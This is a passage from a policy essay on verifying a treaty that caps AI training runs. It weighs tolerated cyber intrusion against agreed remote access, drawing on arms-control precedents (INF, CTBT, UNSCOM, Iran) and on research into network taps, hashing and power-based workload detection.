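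Other objections concern what a state would do with the knowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that deterrence assumes outsiders can recognize a certain level of progress and interrupt it in time. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM has no clear red line, whereas nuclear deterrence has one, a nuclear attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects may become very hard to hack. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

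Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a government would probably threaten sabotage if it saw a rival's AI project as an imminent threat to its survival, whether or not anyone had designed a deterrence regime. They conclude that the useful task is to find measures that make those threats less dangerous. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects calm without such a regime, but it does not make the projects any easier to observe.

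A treaty with a cap on training runs avoids some of these difficulties. The cap is the red line that MAIM lacks, and A can test compliance by counting chip-hours and need not judge how close B is to superintelligence. MAIM also gives B a reason to keep A out that the treaty does not, because A watches a laboratory so that it can sabotage it if necessary. B would be tolerating reconnaissance for an attack on itself, and AI Frontiers describes it as an open question whether either power would accept this.

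### Defensive intrusions that look like attacks

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, which then arms in response. Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that network intrusion makes this dilemma especially bad. A government that wants the option of a precise cyberattack has to enter the target network long beforehand to study it and build a tool that works there. Governments also break in for defensive reasons. The same access can be used to observe or to attack, so a government that finds an intruder in an important network may prepare for an attack that nobody intended.

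States do sometimes intrude for defensive reasons. In an excerpt from the same book, Buchanan describes how the NSA responded to a group of Chinese hackers that it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The NSA hacked five computers the group used and discovered its future targets and new tools, which helped American defenders block it. China could hardly have recognized this as self-defense. A's officer in the cloud company's network would have the same problem, because the officer could not prove that verifying the treaty was the only aim.

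Spying can also do damage by accident. Buchanan recalled in a 2017 interview with Defense One that a failed American attempt to spy on Syria had reportedly cut the country's internet connection in 2012.

Lindsay replies that the dilemma has not had the predicted results. In researcher Jacquelyn Schneider's war games, American officials and officers avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. States that suffered real intrusions mostly did nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. An intruder also has a selfish reason for restraint, because sabotage usually reveals its access and ends its spying. For example, A would lose its view of B's job records if it stopped a single run.

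Buchanan accepts that no state had answered a cyberattack with a physical strike, but points to some intrusions that officials misread. In 1998 senior American officials feared that intrusions into military computers were the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The intruders were three teenagers and a 20-year-old who did it for fun. When Russian spies copied files from unclassified American networks around the same time, the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. Neither case led to fighting, but Buchanan's argument requires only that officials can mistake the purpose of an intrusion, as both cases show.

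### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman identify a different danger, which remains even if B knows exactly what A is doing. Monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating may also give the observer a military advantage, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, B accepts openness only up to the point where A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If A needs to see more than that to detect a violation, no deal is possible.

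Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases, had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help organize its overthrow. The obstruction sustained the suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons, and so contributed to the invasion of 2003.

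Ordinary spying does not raise the trade-off in this model, because A would do it with or without an agreement. That favors tacit toleration, in which B gives A only what A could take anyway. A promise to leave A's access in place is closer to opening a site to inspectors, except that B has even less control over what A sees. Intrusion lacks what Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A host can choose an inspector's route and knows what human eyes can see. To show B that its software reads only job records, A would have to explain how the software works, which could reveal capabilities that A uses elsewhere.

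The trade-off is milder where civilian companies run the sites and few other secrets are kept nearby. This is true of some AI data centers, but not of a cloud that also serves B's defense ministry. Coe and Vaynman also deduce that if monitoring gave the observer no military advantage, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting the forbidden weapon. So A and B have more to gain from monitoring that reveals only compliance than from monitoring that reveals more.

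### Two tests from Iran

Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010, shows how espionage can lead to sabotage. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, the attackers first used other code to spy extensively on Iranian targets, then used the information they gathered in the attack. Stuxnet broke centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, about a thousand by most estimates. The United States and Israel are widely held responsible, though neither officially claimed or explained the operation. If Iran had found the spying code before the attack and tolerated it as a harmless check on its nuclear program, it would have made a serious mistake.

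Supporters of toleration can answer that Stuxnet did not start a war. Rebecca Slayton, another contributor to the 2018 roundtable, describes it as an alternative to the open bombing raid some in Israel wanted. Iran kept enriching uranium and signed a nuclear agreement in 2015. But Iranian hackers attacked American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. That September, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the International Atomic Energy Agency. The sabotage seems to have made Iran more suspicious even of inspectors it had admitted by agreement.

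The Obama administration also used intrusions to prepare military options in case its nuclear talks with Iran failed. A Lawfare review of Buchanan's book describes an operation called Nitro Zeus, in which American hackers targeted the Fordo enrichment site and entered Iran's financial, transport and air defense systems. If Iran had discovered these intrusions during the talks, a truthful American assurance that they were only a precaution probably would not have helped.

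The intrusions at the talks themselves had a milder result. In June 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that sophisticated spying software had infected venues connected with the nuclear negotiations. It did not name a government, though many analysts suspected Israel, which denied involvement. The negotiators reached their agreement about five weeks later, so discovering an intrusion need not ruin an arms negotiation. But the case only weakly supports toleration, because the suspected spy was not a party to the talks and the software gathered information without threatening any machinery.

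A related dispute showed that governments care how a spy uses its findings. That March, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Israel spied on the talks and passed what it learned to members of the US Congress to weaken support for a deal. Israel denied that report too. American officials seemed to mind the lobbying more than the spying. B would presumably stop tolerating the intrusion sooner if A used B's records to campaign against the treaty than if A used them to check the cap.

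### How much a clean result is worth

The value of A's access depends on what B knows about it. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is cheating. With access to the job records, A would catch a cheater 80 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest state 5 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 80 of the 100 cheaters and 45 of the 900 honest states would set off an alarm. An alarm therefore raises the chance of cheating to 80 in 125, or 64 percent. The other 875 cases include 20 cheaters, so a clean result lowers the chance to 2.3 percent.

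Now suppose that B knows which records A reads and stages them, so that A catches only 30 percent of cheaters. (Whether staging breaches the treaty is a separate question.)

| | Secret access | Access that B knows and stages |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters caught | 80% | 30% |
| False alarms | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of cheating after an alarm | 64% | 40% |
| Chance of cheating after a clean result | 2.3% | 7.6% |

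A clean result now only slightly lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating, which started at 10 percent. If A doesn't realize that B is staging the records, it will still put that chance at 2.3 percent after a clean result, when the true figure is more than three times as high. Alarms also become less reliable, because staging removes some of the true ones but none of the false ones. If A responded to every alarm with sabotage, it would hit an honest state 36 percent of the time with secret access and 60 percent of the time with staged access.

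Checking the same records more often does not repair the damage, because a false record that deceived A in March will probably deceive it in April. With secret access, a second clean result would lower the chance that B is cheating to about 0.5 percent if the two checks were independent. Under open toleration, A would do better to check another source that B cannot fake as easily, such as electricity use. If checking that source exposed half of all cheaters, with the same 5 percent rate of false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance from 7.6 to 4.1 percent.

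Open toleration might still reduce cheating, since B would know that A was looking, but the reduction would have to be large. With staged access, a clean result would leave a 2.3 percent chance of cheating only if A's starting estimate had fallen from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The access is unlikely to deter B that much once B has learned to deceive A through it.

The United States faced this problem with satellites in 1979, when it feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites and would use them to hide weapons more effectively, according to Vaynman. Members of Congress asked whether the satellites could still verify SALT II. An observer may also assume that the target hides everything. Given Iraq's record of concealment, American analysts in 2002 did not expect to find direct evidence of weapons programs there, so finding none did not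 reassure them. Similarly, if A believed that B staged its records, B could not use them to prove its innocence.

Openness is less harmful when the evidence is hard to fake. Vaynman thinks widely available satellite images may deter violations because everyone knows how much they show. B would need major construction work to fake a missile silo convincingly, but it can falsify a table of chip-hours by editing the numbers.

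### What is different about AI

Unlike a photograph of a missile, a copy of B's model weights would give A the model itself. Access could therefore give A more than the better targeting and planning that worry Coe and Vaynman. AI Frontiers warns that there is "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing secrets to overtake it. B cannot easily confirm that A is keeping a promise not to copy, so it has to judge toleration by what A could take, which makes toleration riskiest for whichever side is ahead.

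AI also makes evidence easier to forge. In 2021, Vaynman described how a state could generate fake satellite images to mislead analysts or waste their time, since a few known fakes force them to check many genuine images. Language models can now forge emails, logs and technical reports. A third party could also plant such files in the hope that A would accuse B.

If A finds proof, it may be unable to show it to allies or its own public without exposing its source. Accusations based on secret intelligence therefore tend to amount, in Vaynman's words, to "just trust us". Governments can sometimes avoid this problem by using commercial satellite images, but there is no commercial source for a cloud company's job records. A treaty right to intrude would ease the problem because A could admit which networks it had entered, but tacit toleration would not.

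Finally, automation is making intrusions easier, so there will be more to misread. Suppose each discovery has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious crisis. Twenty discoveries a year would carry a combined risk of about 2 percent, and two thousand would carry a risk of about 86 percent. The second figure is probably too high, because officials get used to routine events and may react less to each one. But they would also find it harder to notice an intrusion that was the start of an attack. Nina Kollars, writing in the 2018 roundtable, suggests that uncertainty about who is behind an intrusion can make governments slower to retaliate. The same uncertainty would let other states and criminals exploit B's tolerance of A.

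### When toleration would help

Whether tolerated intrusion calms or inflames a rivalry depends heavily on timing. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) examines both sides of the debate in situations ranging from relative peace to impending war, and most of the reassuring evidence comes from the peaceful end. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed serious cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so their past restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave in one. Defenders also search their networks harder in a crisis, so they are likely to find old intrusions at the worst moment. The two governments had no crisis channel for cyber incidents in 2020. The AI channel they agreed on in September 2026 might help if A were willing to use it to admit to spying.

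The danger also depends on which network the intruder enters. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Intrusion into a commercial data center with no military customers carries much less of that risk. B could also keep job records on machines from which nobody can reach the weights or stop a run. B could then more easily believe that an intruder found there was only checking compliance.

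Tacit toleration would probably calm the rivalry between states A and B if they were at peace, if A had no policy of sabotage and stayed out of model weights and military systems, and if other evidence made it hard for B to fake the records A found. Both sides would also need roughly equal access, since a state that is spied on much more than it spies has little reason to be patient. If A claimed a right to sabotage projects it feared, or if its access reached weights or military systems, B would be right to treat each intrusion as a threat, and toleration would mostly give A more chances to frighten B.

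A public declaration by itself looks like the worst of the three forms. B's engineers would learn what to stage for A's intruders, B's voters would know whom to blame, and A still could not show anyone its evidence. A treaty right can let A show its evidence and can set firm limits on its access, but only if B can identify A's officers, confine them to certain records and check what they took. Under those conditions, A would give up nearly everything that made its access covert.

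## Agreed remote access as a substitute for intrusion

If a treaty gave A the right to intrude, with enough controls for B to check the intrusion, the arrangement would be close to agreed remote access, in which one state monitors another's computing sites through channels the other has accepted by treaty. A would still learn how many chip-hours the laboratory used, but from equipment that B had examined and allowed in.

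B's consent settles the legal question between A and B, as long as A stays within its terms. It also makes the monitoring easier for B to accept. B knows where the channel is, so the cloud company can remove any unfamiliar user without wondering whether it is a treaty inspector. Engineers from both sides can take the equipment apart before it is installed, and the two governments can agree in advance on which data it may send out of the building. B can record everything that a sealed device sends over a single cable, whereas it has no way to check an intruder's promise to read only job records.

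A gives up surprise in return. B knows what the equipment measures, can plan around it, and can unplug it at any time. Arms inspectors have worked with both problems for decades.

### A factory gate, a camera and a seismograph

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gate day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, that had worked on the banned Pershing II.

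Neither team could move freely around the factory it monitored. The inspectors measured vehicles that were large enough to carry a banned missile or stage, and at Votkinsk they could look inside a missile canister up to eight times a year. The Americans later installed an X-ray machine there to scan part of each missile. In March 1990 the Soviet side sent several missiles out unscanned during a dispute over how the machine worked, and the two governments had to negotiate its use in more detail. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. They let each government check whether banned missiles were leaving through the monitored gate, but not whether they were being built elsewhere.

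The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also monitors places where its inspectors are absent, using cameras to watch stored nuclear material and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Some of this equipment sends encrypted images or a log of openings to the agency remotely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two IAEA practices that would suit data centers. Inspectors can read a device's log on site while the owner watches, and the owner can examine a random sample of devices for hidden functions.

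Iran showed how a host can end such monitoring. In February 2021 it stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency recordings from the agency's cameras but left the cameras running, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of them. The agency could not reconstruct what had happened in the meantime, but it knew exactly when its evidence had stopped. An intelligence service reading job records staged by the host would not know when it had stopped receiving real evidence.

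The test-ban monitoring network is the closest precedent for agreed remote access. Its plan provides for 321 stations, which monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for signs of explosions or sample the air for radioactive material. According to the American commentary on *Article IV*, each host state owns and operates its stations under the authority of the treaty's technical secretariat. The treaty organization pays for authenticating the data, which makes tampering easier to detect. Every party has equal access to the raw and processed data. The secretariat may not rule on whether a state has complied, so each government draws its own conclusion. Although the treaty is not in force, the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

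A seismic station reveals little about its host country other than ground motion. But evidence for verifying an AI treaty has to come from computers that also hold trade secrets and customers' files, so the treaty's designers have to find ways for inspectors to check data without seeing it.

### Recording traffic without reading it

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into confirming that the declared work is what the host claims, and confirming that the host did no undeclared work, either on known chips or at hidden sites. For known chips, one proposal is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes how A could use taps without reading B's data:

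1. Taps at B's data center capture evidence of what ran there.
2. A receives only a signed hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, and nobody can practically work back from it to the contents.
3. B keeps the full records.
4. A later picks some hashes at random, and B must supply the matching records to a secure facility.
5. Computers in the facility check the records and report the result to A.

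B cannot rewrite a record later, because the new version would not match the hash. A needs few checks. If B has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design for the capturing device, which sits where data enters and leaves a site. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives B a copy of everything the device sends to A, so B can confirm that only hashes go out. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to hide a message.

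Under this design, B could still smuggle out information by hiding it in tiny variations in a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method could carry about 0.1 bits per token even when A checks the answers. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The device also cannot detect a forbidden run whose results stay inside the site.

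Taps between the chips would help with that, but Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the tap would have to store random samples. The fastest links are also proprietary and built closely into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* proposes placing a checking processor directly on each chip's data path.

Hashes protect secrets from A, but B must store the plain records for as long as A may ask for them. In a shared cloud, those records could include the hospital's patient files. The rule would create a large new archive for other intruders to steal, even though its purpose is to spare the cloud company an intrusion.

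The gateway device, which is more complex than a seismic station, was still a design in June, though Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Re-running a sample

A matching hash shows that B has not changed a record, but the record may have been false from the start. To check this, A can have trusted computers repeat part of the declared work. The laboratory saves its model at intervals during training, so the computers can start from one saved version, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the results. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10^25 operations takes 10^22 operations, which is about 7,000 hours on one H100 chip or three days on a hundred.

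These computers would need the laboratory's code, data and weights, so A cannot keep the computers in its own intelligence headquarters. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" in which A provides and protects the machines, so that B cannot tamper with the results. B controls every outgoing connection and supervises the operators to prevent A from taking the weights. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme with two main parts, a mutually verified data center and special verification hardware at the sites being checked.

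A laboratory might invent a training history that passes the test. Checkers can require starting weights that are demonstrably random, or test whether the model remembers the data it supposedly saw last. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses. Comparing results is also difficult because chips round numbers in different orders, so an honest repeat may give slightly different results. *Trusting What You Cannot See (2026)* handles this for training by accepting differences below a set threshold, so a cheater could still hide small changes.

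A better answer now exists for inference, meaning the use of a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the checker knows the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. The exceptions were some compressed models that used a particular kind of arithmetic. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so A does not need to own the same chips as B. Repeating B's inference exactly would remove most of B's room to smuggle out a model in a chatbot's answers. The method does not yet cover training, which A and B want to cap.

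### Reports from the chips, and from their power cables

B's chips could also sign a certificate of each job they ran. This would give A the most precise evidence, and if the chips checked the job internally, A would not have to see the code. But A would be trusting chips that B controls and might have designed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Designers often cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

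Simpler readings may be enough to tell training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from the power, temperature and memory figures that Nvidia chips already report. The result holds only if B cannot forge the readings.

A could avoid that problem with its own sensor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a probe clamped around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A detector using the probe's signal distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. When training was disguised by mixing small updates with ordinary answers, a detector not trained on that disguise caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in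 power during each update raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The raw signal also needs protection, because other researchers have used similar emissions to reconstruct a model's design.

In November, Kimpson (2026) reversed the approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The detector learns what permitted work looks like on a chip and raises an alarm at anything else, so A does not have to anticipate B's tricks. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate detectors on 50,000 chips would raise about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to look for patterns across many chips.

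Kimpson also found that B can defeat the detector by secretly training a model while A records the permitted work, because the detector then treats training as normal. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one kind of disguised run, and the detector's output showed no sign of a problem. A's inspectors would therefore need to control the chip during the recording. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights.

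If A and B signed their treaty tomorrow, they would have to rely on cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, and they could also limit the cables between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow outside connection can be used to answer customers' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Limiting the cables looks like the most promising early measure, because A needs no access to code and B reveals hardly anything.

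### How inspectors in Iraq lost their access

Consent protects B only if A does not use the agreed channel for something else. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had accepted this as a condition of the ceasefire. Governments lent the commission experts and gave it intelligence. Although Iraq constantly obstructed its work, the commission destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and in 1995 got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons program.

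The commission also placed cameras at industrial sites, and a radio relay carried their pictures to its headquarters in Baghdad. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in that system to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission's leaders. In January, American officials had told reporters that spies had worked undercover in the inspection teams.

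By then the inspectors had left Iraq, shortly before American and British planes bombed it in December 1998. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. It had been obstructing the commission for years before the revelations, so espionage was not the only reason. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it much harder for their defenders to revive the commission. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Inspections resumed in November 2002, after almost four years.

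The relay system carried legitimate pictures, and Iraq could not tell that it was also being used for something else. B should therefore insist on opening any device it chooses, with enough spares for A to replace whatever B takes apart. The two sides could also install identical equipment from a shared design. If A added a hidden function, B might then find it, copy it and use it to spy on A. These measures would not remove the conflict between monitoring and security, but they would give B more assurance than A's word alone.

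### Agreed access and intrusion compared

The table assumes that the monitoring equipment works as its designers intend, which nobody has yet shown at the scale of a data center.

| | Agreed remote access | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Could account for nearly all large-scale computing | Covers only the systems A manages to enter |
| Undeclared sites | No coverage | Some coverage, if A finds the site and its network |
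| Resistance to deception | B knows the method, but hashes and random checks make lying risky | Good while B is unaware, poor once B can stage records |
| Exposure of secrets | Limited in advance, and B can check the limits | Anything A can reach |
| Legality | Lawful toward every state that has agreed | Disputed without consent |
| Usability as public proof | Good, because B accepted the source | Poor, because A must expose its method and B can call the records forgeries |

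State C can also agree to host the equipment without joining the treaty, and the equipment would then cover the servers in C. Once agreed access works, A has little reason to prefer intrusion at declared sites.

Undeclared sites are the main difficulty. Scher and Thiergart propose finding them mainly by tracking chips from the factory onward. Nvidia has announced a tool for verifying where its chips are, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That precision could show that a chip had left the country, but not which building it was in. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, including cyber intelligence, as one of six layers of verification because it can work without the host's help. They warn that it is more adversarial than the other layers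 and harder for third parties to check.

### When intelligence points to a site

States can use intelligence to decide where to look, and inspectors with agreed access can then find out what is there. The CTBT provides for this in paragraph 37 of Article IV, which allows a request for an on-site inspection to be based on data from the monitoring network, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both.

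Under the timetable in the American commentary, the treaty's director-general passes the request to the suspected state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. Four days would be slow for AI, since a site with 50,000 H100 chips can finish a run at the cap in six days. The building and chips would remain, but B could use the time to wipe the records. The 24-hour deadline in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues suits the problem better.

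Inspections also correct intelligence mistakes. In the earlier example, secret access to job records raised alarms about 80 cheaters and 45 honest states. Suppose inspectors then visit all 125, find the evidence in 90 percent of the guilty cases and wrongly report a breach in 1 percent of the innocent ones. They would confirm 72 real breaches and make, on average, less than one false accusation. A confirmed alarm would then be right more than 99 percent of the time, up from 64 percent. If inspectors found nothing, the chance that the state was cheating would fall to 15 percent. That is still above A's initial estimate of 10 percent, so after a clean inspection A should be less worried but still interested in the site.

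### Does a stolen clue spoil the request?

Suppose A found the site by breaking into a network in B. B could refuse the inspection on the ground that A's evidence is unlawful. The CTBT's wording would help B, because paragraph 37 repeats the condition that such evidence be obtained consistently with international law. The request must also include all the data on which it is based, so A could not name a building without explaining its evidence. The council would then face the same dispute over whether remote intrusion violates sovereignty, and would have 96 hours to resolve it.

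International courts have been less strict about unlawfully obtained evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ condemned Britain's minesweeping but still relied on what the sweep found to hold Albania responsible. Albania had not asked the court to exclude that evidence. A treaty can set a stricter rule, as the CTBT does, but general international law does not seem to require one.

The IAEA's dealings with Iran are a closer parallel. In 2020 the agency asked to visit two Iranian sites, partly, by most accounts, because of the nuclear archive that Israel had stolen. Iran refused for months, arguing that claims invented by intelligence services did not oblige it to grant access. The agency's board backed the request, and Iran let the inspectors in that summer. Their samples contained processed uranium. The agency could then base its questions on its own samples, so how the sites had first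 come to light mattered much less.

So a stolen clue need not ruin the inspector's evidence. The stronger objection is that accepting such clues rewards theft. If every successful break-in gets A an inspection, A will break into more networks, and B will have less reason to host the treaty's equipment. A and B could reduce that incentive by admitting only lawfully obtained evidence in a formal request for an inspection. A might still use a stolen file to decide where to point a satellite and then submit the photograph, and B could rarely prove it. But A would at least need independent evidence, which would protect B against a forged or misread file.

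The small quota of inspections without a stated reason, which would help after an eviction, would also avoid this dispute. The inspectors could accept tips from any government but should report back only what they find about compliance with the treaty. Otherwise A's intelligence service could choose sites based on what else it might learn there, and B would soon have the same complaint as Iraq.

B may refuse access even when the evidence is lawful. In 1993 the IAEA's board saw American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and demanded access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors did not learn at the time what the sites contained, but other governments could see the refusal for themselves, and the United States did not have to reveal a secret source to prove it.
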